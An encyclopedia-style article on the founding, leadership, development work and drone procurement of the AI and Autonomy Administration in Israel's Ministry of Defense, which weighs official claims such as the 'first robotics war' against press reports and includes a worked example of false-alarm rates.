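# The AI and Autonomy Administration of Israel's Ministry of Defense

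## Why the ministry set up an AI and autonomy administration

The AI and Autonomy Administration is the part of Israel's Ministry of Defense that develops artificial intelligence and autonomous systems for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some or all of a task without continuous human control. The administration belongs to the ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D in official English texts, MAFAT in Hebrew). The ministry announced its plan for the administration in February 2023 and inaugurated it on 31 December 2024. English-language sources also call it the AI and Autonomy Directorate or the AI and Autonomy PEO, an American abbreviation for "program executive office".

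The administration's official task is to lead research, development and force build-up in AI and autonomy for every branch of the military, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's inauguration notice, *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025). Force build-up means developing, buying and organizing military capabilities, while the IDF is responsible for using them in operations.

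### MAFAT and the division of labor with the IDF

The ministry's Director General runs the civilian side of Israel's defense establishment, and the IDF's chief of the General Staff runs the military side. Both answer to the minister of defense. The ministry explains how the two sides divide responsibilities in its annual freedom-of-information report, *דוח משרד הביטחון לשנת 2023 ע"פ חוק חופש המידע*. The IDF defines the operational need and the technical requirement, and allocates the money. The ministry manages the order or contract, handles commercial matters and pays the supplier. It also looks after the industrial base that the army depends on.

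MAFAT is a joint body of the ministry and the IDF, staffed by civilians and soldiers. Its head sits on the IDF General Staff and in the ministry's management, according to its *About The Directorate*. MAFAT maintains the laboratories, test sites and skilled people that weapons development needs, tries out new ideas in early prototypes, and buys research and development for the IDF with the service branches' own budgets. Its home page lists 1,800 projects a year and 300 active startups.

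MAFAT uses program administrations for major weapon systems that need a lot of development. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense report, such an administration has overall responsibility for its project, including development, equipping the forces, logistics and later improvements. The Israeli technology outlet CTech reported on the inauguration in *Israel will deploy units combining human fighters with autonomous tools*, which lists three existing bodies that the new administration would work alongside: the Israel Missile Defense Organization, the Space and Satellite Administration and the UAV Administration, which deals with unmanned aircraft.

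Those three each have a recognizable class of product, but AI can go into an interceptor, a satellite or a drone, so the new administration's field overlaps with theirs. MAFAT's head promised at the inauguration that it would work "synergistically" with the other development administrations, but the notice contains no rule for who leads when, for instance, the project is software for an unmanned aircraft. The administration's job also seems to include buying. *Israel's new AI initiative is set to enhance its military edge*, Lappin's article for the news agency JNS, lists acquisition among its duties. The official notice doesn't use the word, but acquisition fits both the term "force build-up" and the ministry's definition of a program administration.

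### Defense AI before the administration

The IDF already used a good deal of AI by 2023. Inbar Dolinko and Liran Antebi surveyed who was building it in *Embracing the Organized Mess*, a 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Dolinko had worked at the Israeli defense ministry and Antebi had advised it, so they saw the field fairly closely. They found that no single Israeli body oversaw it as of May 2023.

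Much of the work was done inside the IDF. Unit 8200, part of Military Intelligence, built AI programs for intelligence work. The study's examples of IDF intelligence tools include the Gospel, a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides. The Gospel recommends possible targets. The Computer and IT Directorate had its own technology unit, LOTEM, and a new division for information and AI. One of that division's projects warned soldiers near Gaza of anti-tank missiles. Another picked out suspicious patterns in video from the Syrian border, so that human observers saw the important footage first.

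MAFAT ran public data-science competitions. With the Israel Innovation Authority and the Ministry of Innovation, it also set up a national program for processing Hebrew and Arabic, for which tools lagged behind those for English. The defense companies had their own large projects. Elta, a subsidiary of the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries, was developing Carmel, an armored vehicle meant to operate with a crew of two. Israel Aerospace Industries itself held a ministry contract for Standoff In, a secret program in which armed uncrewed vehicles would go ahead of soldiers who controlled them from a safe distance. The IDF and the ministry led most AI programs jointly, but individual branches developed and managed some on their own.

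Dolinko and Antebi called this arrangement an "organized mess". They attributed it to an informal culture, a habit of letting the market drive technology, and threats that required quick responses, and they thought it had served Israel well. People and ideas moved easily between the army, universities and companies. But Israel lacked national funding for defense AI and an institution that could plan and carry out projects across the whole field. Dolinko and Antebi counted both gaps among the biggest hurdles ahead.

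Secrecy also led defense agencies to withhold data, algorithms and sometimes even results from one another, and they had to make do with their own databases and hardware. This hampers machine learning, because a model needs many examples and a single agency may hold only a few images of what it wants to detect. The study proposed a more institutionalized set-up, with a national plan, oversight and a budget.

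The ministry's own account of the problem is much shorter. In its notice, the ministry gave the purpose as centralizing and advancing AI and autonomous capabilities within the defense establishment, and the head of MAFAT spoke of uniting everyone from researchers to operators "under one roof". This matches Dolinko and Antebi's diagnosis, but it cannot have come from their study, which appeared after the ministry had announced its plan. The match is also only partial, because although the administration was to bring together experts from the IDF's technological units, the notice does not place Unit 8200, or any other unit, under its command.

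Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told Lappin that the Israeli ministry already integrated its AI efforts better than any other country, and that the new body would extend the lead. He was comparing Israel with much larger organizations, above all the American military, and offered no measurements. Dolinko and Antebi were asking whether the existing arrangement would be adequate in the future, so both judgments can be right. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America gave Lappin a different reason for a central body. He said AI would change how the IDF fights, and that changes of that size need support from someone senior.

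A MAFAT administration could not fill the gap in civilian policy. A government committee formed in 2018 had asked for NIS 1–2 billion a year over five years to make Israel a leader in AI, but five elections between April 2019 and November 2022 disrupted the effort, and the government never endorsed the plan. Seven weeks before the administration opened, State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman reported that Israel still had no long-term national AI strategy (*The State Comptroller Published a Report on AI and Cyber*, 2024). The government did not approve a separate National AI Directorate, in the Prime Minister's Office, until September 2025, according to CTech's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy*.

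### From announcement to inauguration

Eyal Zamir took office as Director General on 1 February 2023, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Maj. Gen. (ret.) Eyal Zamir Appointed as the New Director General* (2023). On 22 February, he presented a multi-year plan at the ministry's annual work plan conference and said "we are establishing a new directorate" under MAFAT, according to the trade publisher GBP. The directorate was to cover AI, robotics, autonomous technology, energy and "disruptive innovation".

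"We are establishing" can mean that the directorate had already been set up or that it soon would be, and accounts differ. The ministry's headline the next day used the future tense, *New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI* (2023). Egozi (2023) wrote the same day, in *Israel's Ministry of Defense focuses on cutting-edge technologies*, that the ministry "has established" it. Dolinko and Antebi's summary says that a directorate "was established" in 2023, while the body of their study describes the announcement of one. Accounts that give 2023 as the founding year are using the date of the announcement.

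Zamir told the Herzliya Conference, an annual security forum, on 22 May 2023 that the ministry was still "working to establish" an organization for AI and robotics, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *IMOD Director General, MG (res) Eyal Zamir's Remarks at the 2023 Herzliya* (2023). The description no longer included energy, and Zamir spoke about the Iron Beam laser as a separate project. By the time of a defense technology summit in Tel Aviv on 10 December 2024, the name had changed to AI and Autonomy, and the decision was "being implemented these days", according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *AI Isn't Just Another Innovation* (2024). The administration was inaugurated on 31 December. The ministry published its notice on 1 January 2025, which is probably why The Jerusalem Post dates the opening to January.

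The ceremony took place more than twenty-two months after the announcement. Neither the inauguration notice nor the statement from the December summit includes a reason for the gap. The war that began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is an obvious possible cause, but there is no direct evidence for this, and seven of those months had passed before the war started.

The evidence of the war's effect on the ministry is mixed. Keeping the army supplied surely took up attention, but work on new technology continued. According to MAFAT figures in CTech's *A country that does not invest in AI today will be left*, the ministry signed contracts with 86 startups between the outbreak of the war and December 2024, five times as many as in the year before. The ministry also opened new offices during the war. Its report for 2023 lists two wartime administrations, Ofek Hadash and Ofek Tzfoni, for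 rebuilding communities and civilian infrastructure. Zamir called the AI body the ministry's first new administration in over two decades, which, given those two, can only be true of administrations that develop weapons and technology. A senior official of the Civil Service Commission attended the inauguration, which suggests that creating government posts was part of the process, but it is unknown whether this caused any delay.

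### What the administration is for

At the inauguration, Zamir said the new capabilities should strengthen operational superiority, reduce casualties, raise the tempo of operations and make better use of resources. Daniel Gold, the head of MAFAT, set a further aim of "global leadership in military AI and autonomy". Zamir had cited cyber as the model at Herzliya, saying that Israel became a cyber power because it recognized early how much the field would matter, and that the mission now was to do the same with AI.

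The notice gives no target or date for any of these aims, and some are vague. For example, it lists "reducing casualties" without specifying whose. CTech reports Zamir speaking of less harm to human life in general, but in the December speech he mentioned saving lives directly after promising to strengthen Israel's own forces. The intended degree of autonomy is also unclear. In December Zamir foresaw both mixed units of soldiers and machines and fully autonomous units "capable of making their own decisions", with robots dominating the battlefield within ten to fifteen years. The official English text from the inauguration three weeks later mentioned only soldiers and autonomous systems working together.

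Greenberg (2025), the Israel correspondent of Defense News, gave a more practical motive, writing that officials hoped to spend less manpower and money on wars. This is plausible given the war's toll on personnel. By 2 January 2025, the IDF had lost 891 soldiers in the war and counted about 5,570 injured. It had called up roughly 360,000 reservists, a third of whom had served more than 150 days. But Greenberg does not name or quote an official who expressed this hope, and the closest match in the notice is Zamir's phrase "optimizing resource utilization".

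Zamir announced the directorate more than seven months before the reservists' call-up, so the strain of this war cannot have been the original reason for it, though it may well have become a reason to finish setting it up. The wish to do more with fewer soldiers was older, as Carmel's crew of two shows.

### Leaders and budget

Zamir was the IDF's deputy chief of staff from 2018 to 2021 and coordinated the army's multi-year plan in that post, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Minister Yoav Galant has appointed Major General (Ret.) Eyal Zamir*. He has since become the IDF's chief of staff and is creating a separate branch there for unmanned systems and AI, according to CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*.

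Amir Baram succeeded Zamir as the ministry's Director General after Defense Minister Israel Katz chose him in February 2025. Baram had served in the IDF for 37 years, most recently as the deputy chief of staff responsible for force build-up, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Minister Israel Katz has decided to appoint IDF Deputy Chief of* (2025). Both men had held the army's second-highest post before moving to the ministry, which handles procurement and development for the army.

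Gold has headed MAFAT since 2016. He still held the post when Israel's president visited MAFAT in August 2026, as the Israel Ministry of Defense's *President of the State of Israel visits the DDR&D* (2026) reports. He is therefore the only senior figure to have stayed in the same post from the announcement through the administration's first year and a half.

Yaron Sarig runs the administration. The inauguration notice does not include the name of the administration's head, but Sarig held the title by December 2025, when the Israel Ministry of Defense published a summit speech as *This is the First Robotics War* (2025). According to a February 2026 interview in The Jerusalem Post, which spells the name Sherig, Sarig is a 44-year-old reserve colonel trained in electrical engineering and physics who started out in Military Intelligence, spent most of a military career at MAFAT and now has about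 100 employees.

The administration's budget is not public. In May 2023 Zamir promised the largest direct investment in research and development the ministry had ever made, but the ministry declined to give figures for AI, according to CTech's *Our mission is to turn the State of Israel into an AI*. The inauguration notice has none either. This is normal, because the detailed budgets of the ministry and the IDF are classified, and Dolinko and Antebi point out that even some members of parliament cannot see them. According to their chapter on funding, the one large sum in their study, NIS 550 million, came from a national program for infrastructure, training and research, which a civilian-led committee had proposed before Zamir took office. It could easily be mistaken for a military AI budget because their summary introduces it under defense.

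## How the administration develops systems for the field

The fullest public account of how the administration works is an interview that Sarig gave to the Hebrew daily Maariv, which The Jerusalem Post published in English in February 2026. The administration works in an office tower in greater Tel Aviv, behind armored doors with fingerprint scanners. The vast majority of its roughly 100 employees are engineers and researchers, in fields including data engineering, robotics, physics and communications. Some have operational backgrounds, which should help when a product goes to the troops. The administration cooperates with the Air Force and the Navy but focuses mainly on ground forces.

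Sarig and his staff described parts of the process, and other accounts of MAFAT and the IDF fill in some of the rest. Sarig did not lay out a formal procedure, so the order of the steps is partly an inference.

### From a request to a contract

A project starts with something that a combat unit lacks. In The Jerusalem Post's article, a company commander with hundreds of days of combat experience asks for data from all forces to be combined in real time, without anyone speaking on the radio, and for an "operational WhatsApp" on his phone. MAFAT also looks for ideas among reservists, many of whom work in technology companies. Colonel Yishai Kohn, who heads its planning, economics and IT department, invited any reservist with an idea from the battlefield to come forward, according to JNS's *‘Over 100 start-ups contributed to Israel’s war effort’* (2025).

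Under the ministry's division of labor, the IDF then has to turn the commander's request into a technical requirement and find the money. Sarig mentioned contact with the army's Planning Directorate but did not explain who chooses between competing requests or who writes the specification. This omission is significant because projects as different as a messaging app for one company and a secure network for the whole army would both fit the commander's request.

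During development, soldiers and officers work alongside the engineers. Some come from the field and others from headquarters to learn about a product, help advance it or give immediate feedback. Sarig said the talk is usually about adapting weapon systems. He also described a "Netflix method", in which software learns what each user or sector needs and shows that first.

The developers mainly use data on terrain and enemy behavior from more than two years of fighting. This should ease the shortage of training examples that Dolinko and Antebi described. Sarig did not specify which units share their data or on what terms. Relying on past combat is also risky, since software trained on the streets of Gaza may do worse in the hills of Lebanon.

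The administration turns to companies for much of the hardware. It has ties with dozens of Israeli startups, mainly in robotics, and reaches some through tenders and others through open calls. In a tender, companies bid to supply something the buyer has already specified, while an open call invites proposals for a problem the buyer does not yet know how to solve. In *קול קורא למחקרים בתחומי ניהול משימה וקבלת החלטות לקבוצת כלים אוטונומיים*, a Ministry of Defense call that predates the administration, MAFAT asked researchers how a group of autonomous machines could manage a mission and make decisions. It also accepted proposals on related topics that the call did not list.

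MAFAT as a whole has several other routes, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *MAFAT For Startups*. It has asked companies for information on drones that can maneuver in cities and on unmanned aircraft for medium payloads. Its Green Lane track contracts directly with small companies, which keep their intellectual property, get paid faster and are exempt from the usual ISO quality standards for two years. The INNOFENSE program gives a company NIS 200,000 and six months to show that an early technology is feasible. INNOTAL, run with the IDF's Technology and Logistics Directorate, tests more mature products on site, and a successful trial can lead to a purchase within six months. The administration may use any of these routes, but the ministry does not link it to a particular one. Sarig gave no criteria for choosing a winner.

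### Testing, feedback and review

Sarig's account of how systems go from development to use doesn't mention an acceptance test, in which someone decides whether a system is good enough to issue. The IDF has had such a step for robots. *The Challenge*, an Israel Defense article that predates the administration, describes an army section responsible for buying, introducing and maintaining robotic systems, and trials on the grounds of the army's Trial and Quality Assurance unit. It is unclear whether the administration's products go through the same trials today, or what standard they would have to meet. Gal Harari, MAFAT's chief technology officer, told The Jerusalem Post that "we are taking more risks after the war" but also that defense needs "extreme reliability", two aims that would conflict in an acceptance test.

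Visiting soldiers bring the developers feedback from the field. When asked about the greatest compliment from fighters in Gaza, one lead developer answered "Xs. A lot of Xs", meaning enemies killed. Counting kills is a one-sided measure of performance. It depends on the soldiers' own judgment of who the dead were, and it omits false alarms and missed threats, which developers need to know about to improve a detection system. They may well collect such figures privately.

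Every quarter, a senior forum reviews whether projects are meeting their schedules, budgets and, above all, operational requirements. The Jerusalem Post attributes these reviews to past high-budget projects that "failed the reality test". It does not identify those projects or the forum's members, or report whether the forum can cancel a project.

The review is part of a move from "boutique products" to industrial-scale development for all maneuvering units. Harari argued for quantity at a conference in December 2025, asking whether ten excellent systems were better than a hundred good ones and adding that "quantity has a quality of its own". Sarig did not discuss the spare parts, repairs and trained operators that a hundred systems would also need, although the ministry's definition of a program administration covers logistics and equipping the forces.

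Baram wants to shorten the time between a request from the field and delivery. On 2 December 2026 he said that the ministry was cutting procurement times because bureaucracy that slows down the battlefield is "a security risk", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. There are no public figures for how long the administration's projects take. In the same newspaper's *MAFAT innovation chief reveals Israel's defense shift since October 7th*, Kohn, whose name it spells Cohen, said that MAFAT got software updates to frontline weapons within days of the Hamas attack and had new capabilities on order within weeks. But this was more than a year before the administration opened, and updating an existing weapon's software is a much smaller job than fielding a new robot.

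### Detecting threats in cluttered terrain

The administration's best-documented technical work is on detection. Sarig described a street in Gaza full of traffic, noise and filth, where soldiers have to pick out the one abnormal figure. Their own vehicles make this harder, because tanks and armored personnel carriers shake the ground and drown out faint signals. The software learns what a normal environment looks like, marks areas that depart from it and filters out the rest. Sarig gave the example of a force guarding a heavy engineering team, a routine task that becomes complex when the surroundings are damaged and constantly changing. These changes must also be a problem for the software, since what is normal in a ruined neighborhood may change with each day's fighting.

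For drones, the task is to relieve the operator of what Sarig called "a sea of video". Software on the drone looks for suspicious movement, specific sounds or spectral anomalies (objects that reflect or emit light differently from their surroundings). It shows the operator only what matters for the mission. The IDF pursued the same idea before the administration existed, in its project for video from the Syrian border.

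The developers told The Jerusalem Post that some of the IDF's maneuvering vehicles already carry AI components, and that some of their applications had helped to find people in destroyed terrain. This fits what Kohn told JNS in December 2025, that the defense establishment had so far used AI mainly in drones and visual intelligence, where products were mature. It is unclear which of these tools the administration developed. Golan Malca, a former head of MAFAT's dual-use division, said that AI had reached about 30% of IDF systems in less than a year after 7 October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-MAFAT official*. If so, much of that AI predates the administration. The percentage is hard to interpret without a definition of "system", which could mean anything from a phone app to a tank.

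The administration is still upgrading optical, acoustic and electromagnetic sensors, including radar, to guard against the kind of surprise that the IDF suffered on 7 October, when Hamas attacked technology that the army had thought resilient. Combining sensors lets one cover for another when dust obscures a camera's view, a nearby tank drowns out other sounds, or rubble produces radar echoes. Sarig did not make clear how far the administration has got in combining them, but the company commander's request for "real-time data fusion" suggests that he did not yet have it in a form he could use.

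### Why small error rates matter

Sarig acknowledged that the systems make errors and said the wise approach was to prepare both the operator and the machine to deal with them. How serious these errors are depends on both how often they occur and how rare real threats are.

Suppose a system observes 10,000 objects, 10 of which are real threats. It detects 95% of the threats and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless objects. That produces 9 or 10 true alarms (10 × 0.95) and about 100 false ones (9,990 × 0.01), so more than nine in ten alarms are false, even though both rates seem good. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change that proportion. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about 10 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

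| Invented case: 10,000 objects, 10 threats, 95% detection | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate | 9 or 10 | about 100 | about 9% |
| 0.1% false-alarm rate | 9 or 10 | about 10 | about 49% |

The same software would also seem far better in heavy fighting than in a quiet sector. If 100 of the 10,000 objects were threats, it would raise 95 true alarms and, at the same 1% false-alarm rate, 99 false ones. Soldiers' praise for a system after a battle may therefore be accurate but a poor guide to how it will perform on an ordinary street.

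Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. If a camera and a microphone each had the original rates, made mistakes independently and raised an alarm only when both detected a threat, false alarms would fall from about 100 to about 1, but the system would miss one threat in ten instead of one in twenty. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because the same event, such as a civilian digging through the ruins of a house, might set off both sensors.

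No real error rates for the administration's systems appear to be public, and Sarig gave none in the interview. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is more accurate. The error rates affect how much a soldier should trust an alarm, and therefore affect human control over the use of force.

### A shared protocol

Sarig's main goal is a "unified operational dialect", a communication protocol that would let systems from different manufacturers, and from the army, Air Force and Navy, exchange information. He sees the current situation as a digital "Tower of Babel". For example, a ground robot could use a threat report from another company's drone only if both encoded position, time and type of object in the same way.

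The plan goes beyond a common format to what The Jerusalem Post describes as a battlefield that works like a chat in natural language, resists enemy disruption and lets forces go from detection to fire within seconds. Sarig alluded to a "ChatGPT of the world of war" that would help operate several weapon systems at once, but declined to elaborate. He said the administration intends to work out the protocol, but gave no date.

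Companies already sell partial solutions. Egozi's *Roboteam Unveils Gaza‑Proven UGV Fleet, New AI HUB* reports that the Israeli robot maker Roboteam has a product that controls different unmanned platforms from a single screen. That helps the operator, but a protocol would have to work between rival companies' machines whichever screen the army bought, so the ministry would probably have to require it in its contracts. The ministry's Merkava and Armored Vehicles Directorate is also working on the problem. Its head, Brigadier General Oren Giber, spoke in December 2025 about integrating robots into tanks and sharing data between combat vehicles in real time, Israel National News reported. If the directorate and the administration settled on different standards, they would add to the incompatibility between systems.

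### The "first robotics war"

Sarig made the best-known claim about the results of this work at a defense technology summit in Tel Aviv on 1 December 2025. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense, Sarig called the conflict "the first robotics war" and said that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems", from drone swarms to ground robots. CTech later repeated the number but attributed it to the same speech, so its report is not independent confirmation.

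The ministry published no breakdown of the total. It could count machines in service at one time or all those sent into the field over two years, including those lost, and almost all of them could be small drones. Sarig said in the same talk that Israel had data from "tens of thousands of hours" of drone operations and "thousands of hours" of ground robotics, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’*. If most of the systems were drones and the data covered all their flights, the average drone flew for less than about ten hours. That would be consistent with cheap, short-lived drones, but the IDF may have recorded only a fraction of the flying.

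The word "autonomous" is also doubtful, and "tens of thousands of unmanned systems" would be a safer reading of Sarig's claim. He showed video of a six-wheeled ground vehicle driving along a path, a column of D9 bulldozers and M113 personnel carriers, and several unmanned M113s opening a route. Smaller robots delivered supplies. He said the systems could operate without GPS. To do that, a machine must work out its own position, but a person may still steer it or choose its task. Israel Aerospace Industries, which supplied some of the technology, has described "fully robotic combat missions" such as clearing paths and dealing with explosive devices, according to the defense publisher Janes. Yet the magazine FORCE describes the company's ground and air robots as "controlled by humans". The two descriptions are compatible if "robotic" means only that nobody was on board.

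The administration can take credit for only part of this deployment. It had been open for eleven of the nearly twenty-six months between the start of the war and the speech. Sarig credited the "entire defense ecosystem" with the deployment and, according to Breaking Defense, said two decades of earlier development had made it possible. The M113 had already served as the test vehicle for autonomous systems in the Carmel program, which Israel Aerospace Industries was chosen to continue in 2021. For the administration itself, Sarig claimed only that it had worked with the IDF to accelerate developments from startups, defense contractors and research institutions. That is plausible, but he did not say in the speech or the interview how many systems reached the field as a result.

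The claim that this was the "first" such war is also debatable, since Malca traced the change in the battlefield to the Russia-Ukraine war. MAFAT does not consider the shift to robots complete. In July 2026, Kohn told The Jerusalem Post that the real leap would come when robots could take over the most dangerous ground missions, such as clearing buildings and villages door by door.

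## Contracts and work with industry

The public accounts of the ministry's three best-documented drone purchases since late 2024 don't mention the AI and Autonomy Administration. It would be expected to appear in contracts, because a program administration equips the forces as well as developing systems for them. MAFAT completed one of the purchases four weeks before the administration opened, and the ministry's procurement directorate ran another. The ministry has not disclosed which office runs the third and probably largest, a program called Digital Bat.

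Sarig has said that the administration finds some of its startups through tenders, so it presumably has its own contracts or a say in MAFAT's. Those contracts are absent from the public record, possibly because they are secret.

| Supplier and date | Run by | Product and quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbit Systems, December 2024 | MAFAT | Intelligence and attack drones, communications; quantity not public | About $40 million |
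| XTEND, August 2025 | Defense Procurement Directorate, with IDF bodies leading the project | 5,000 FPV attack drones, with an option for 5,000 more | About NIS 20 million ($5.9 million) |
| Kela and eyesAtop, July 2026; Airobotics added within weeks | Ministry of Defense, office not public | Digital Bat: several thousand attack drones | Classified; estimated at several hundred million shekels |

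### Elbit's drones and MAFAT's research calls

The contracts with Elbit Systems, one of Israel's large defense companies, were the closest to the administration's field. MAFAT announced on 3 December 2024 that it had completed several of them, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024). The products, which MAFAT, the IDF Ground Forces and Elbit developed together, include intelligence drones that can work in "Seek & Strike" swarms, drones that combine surveillance with attack, and strike systems based on mini-drones for use in cities. Elbit was also to supply communications for unmanned systems.

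The ministry gave no quantities and, as Janes pointed out, did not identify the models. In *Israel's Ministry of Defense creates AI and Autonomy Administration*, Rozouvan mentioned the contracts as background to the administration's launch and thought some of the aircraft would probably use Legion-X, Elbit's software for autonomous missions. The administration may well have taken over the work on swarms once it opened, but there is no public confirmation.

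The administration's name doesn't appear in MAFAT's published calls for research either. The 2024 call on groups of autonomous machines closed five months before the inauguration. MAFAT sent it to eight universities, asking for research on groups of different kinds of machines that have no GPS, cannot communicate with one another and must operate both indoors and outdoors. The Israel Ministry of Defense offered a year's funding for unclassified research, with an option for a second year.

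In November 2025, almost eleven months after the administration opened, the chemistry and biology department of MAFAT's science and technology unit issued its own call for research on AI in biology, including what the military could learn from flocking. At least some AI research therefore still goes through other parts of MAFAT, even though the ministry set up the administration to centralize the field.

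### XTEND's cheap attack drones

On 20 August 2025 the ministry announced that XTEND, a drone company founded in Tel Aviv, had won a tender to supply thousands of first-person-view (FPV) drones to the Ground Forces. A pilot flies these small drones using video from their onboard cameras. The Defense Procurement Directorate ran the purchase through its air and naval unit, while the Ground Forces and the IDF's Technological and Logistics Directorate led the project, according to the ministry's *Israel MOD to Procure Thousands of Drones from XTEND* (2025). XTEND was to deliver the drones over the following months and train the soldiers.

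A day earlier, the Israeli business daily Globes reported in *Xtend to supply Israeli army with 5,000 assault drones*, citing a source close to the matter, that XTEND would supply 5,000 drones at about NIS 3,500 each. The drones would cost about NIS 17.5 million, and control stations and pilots' goggles brought the total to about NIS 20 million. Each drone can carry 2.5 kilograms, enough for a small explosive charge, and is probably meant for a single use. The first batch was to go to special forces, according to Militarnyi's *IDF Purchases FPV Attack Drones for the First Time*.

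The drones' lack of autonomy may explain why the administration had no visible part in this. Globes' *IDF issues tender for 5,000 Israeli-made attack drones* describes the type as fully controlled by the pilot, who needs many hours of training and can easily crash it. XTEND's more autonomous products have closer links to the ministry's developers. According to Ynet's *Israeli firm XTEND, whose drones reportedly killed Sinwar*, the company worked with MAFAT on the AI-based attack drones that it later sold to the American military. Savage's *Israel acquires unmanned swarming capability* reports that XTEND also has a $20 million contract for Urban Capsule, a joint project with the ministry to let XTEND's software control several semi-autonomous machines at once, including those made by other companies. The contract is worth more than three times as much as the FPV order.

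MAFAT objected to the FPV tender's requirement for an analog video transmitter from a company in Hong Kong, but initially lost the argument. It had encouraged the development of digital communications for drones, and critics warned that an enemy could hack or locate the analog equipment. Supporters replied that the part only sends video to the pilot's headset and that the Ground Forces would "sterilize" it. According to Globes, an Israeli alternative would have cost tens of dollars more per drone. An extra $50 per drone, for example, would have added $250,000, or about 4%, to the cost of the 5,000-drone order.

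About 25 suppliers registered for that tender, but several complained that the price was too low to make a profit. Some had dropped out by the next tender, in April 2026. Dronix, which Globes had earlier called the favorite, apparently didn't meet the classification conditions, and Tehiru had left the market for manually flown drones. This time the Ground Forces and the procurement directorate wanted 12,000 FPV drones with features such as night vision, and no longer required Chinese electronics, according to Globes' *IDF to issue tender for 12,000 Israeli-made assault drones*. Globes put the price at NIS 20,000–25,000 per drone and the total at NIS 30 million, but 12,000 drones at that unit price would cost NIS 240–300 million.

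### The Digital Bat tender

Digital Bat is a plan to give the IDF several thousand relatively cheap attack drones that can operate autonomously and in swarms, according to CTech's *Israel's attack-drone tender takes an unexpected turn*. Such drones are much closer to the administration's task than manually flown ones. But press reports attribute every decision in the program simply to the Ministry of Defense, so there is no evidence that the administration ran it or that it didn't.

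The first winners, in July 2026, were two Israeli startups, Kela and eyesAtop. Kela's main product is a command-and-control system that connects sensors, drones and weapons from different makers on one platform, an approach the company compares to Android, according to Globes' *Kela Technologies*. Kela was to provide the open architecture for Digital Bat, and eyesAtop's software was to be the operational "brain", letting one person direct several drones and shortening the time from detection to fire. IDF infantry brigades already use eyesAtop's software widely and have flown more than half a million combat hours with it, according to the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

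Accounts differ on what the two companies had won. According to a July summary on CTech's page of eyesAtop coverage, they were to build the fleet's command-and-control platform, having beaten the American company Ondas. NEWSru.co.il reports the same, and adds that XTEND had already won the tender for the drones. But CTech's August article reports that Kela and eyesAtop had won a tender to supply the drones, and expected to lead their assembly, integration and operation as exclusive suppliers. NEWSru.co.il may have meant XTEND's 2025 order, since Globes refers to a "Bat-type" XTEND drone already in use in Lebanon.

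Two weeks after the award, Kela and eyesAtop learned they would get less work than expected. The ministry had reopened the process and added Airobotics, an Ondas subsidiary that had competed in the original tender and lost. Ondas (2026) announced its award on 11 August as a "multi-million-dollar strategic tender" under which it would lead the development of a new generation of attack drones. The announcement covers the aircraft, its autonomous functions and preparations for production, but gives no quantity and does not mention Kela or eyesAtop. The Jerusalem Post reported that Ondas had beaten Elbit and the state-owned Rafael, both of which have supplied attack drones to the IDF, but did not mention that Ondas had lost the first round.

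Some defense industry officials told CTech that the ministry had changed the rules partway through, and asked what had happened since the original decision to require a new process. Security sources replied that Kela and eyesAtop had won under the original terms, but that the ministry keeps the right to contract with additional suppliers. They said another manufacturer would reduce the risk of disruption and let the army increase production faster if necessary. They acknowledged that this could shrink the first winners' share, and said future orders could also depend on production rates and the IDF's satisfaction with the drones.

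The wish for a spare supplier doesn't explain why the winners had been led to expect an exclusive arrangement, or why the ministry chose Airobotics over the other losing bidders. Wanting a second source of drones is reasonable, and the 2025 FPV tender had also allowed for one, but it was as useful in mid-July, when the ministry named the first winners, as it was two weeks later. The ministry has published no scores showing how close Airobotics came, and told CTech only that it "does not comment on classified tender procedures". Ondas declined to comment and Kela did not respond.

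The amounts are classified too, but CTech cites estimates of several hundred million shekels for the whole program. If NIS 300 million bought 5,000 drones, each would cost NIS 60,000, including its share of the software and development. That is about 17 times the price of XTEND's FPV drone. The estimate would also fit the April tender for 12,000 drones, which Ondas bid on, so the two could conceivably be the same purchase. But the April drones were to be flown by hand, and 12,000 is rather more than "several thousand".

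### Why the ministry buys from startups

MAFAT has published several figures on startups, which measure different things. CTech reported in December 2024 that 86 startups had wartime contracts. In August 2026 Gold said that defense startups had received about $330 million in orders in the first half of that year, double the amount for the same months of 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026). Gold also counted 322 defense-tech companies "under the Ministry's oversight", a category that may include firms with no orders. None of these figures shows how much the administration itself spent.

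One reason to buy from startups is speed. Gold said in December 2024 that MAFAT had created a method for taking a startup and "integrating it into active operations". Rubin gives examples in *Israeli military tech start-ups cash in on two years of war*. Kela's employees, who had served as reservists, built prototype drones guided through a fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, and quickly got them to the front. The robot maker Robotican fitted its machines with thermal sensors to look for survivors after an Iranian missile hit a hospital, and Israeli special forces then adopted the sensors. Both accounts come from the companies, which could benefit from telling them to foreign buyers.

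Baram also wants startups to bring down prices. At the August meeting with about 20 chief executives, where XTEND, Kela and Ondas were represented, he said the ministry was "not choosing between startups and the major manufacturers". He wanted them to compete, but also to form partnerships in which small companies' products become part of large systems. On 2 December 2026 he said "we want more defense companies" and that the ministry was opening the market to competition and speeding up procurement, according to The Jerusalem Post. Baram called this a dramatic change of policy, though the newspaper's account of the speech contains no specific rule or deadline.

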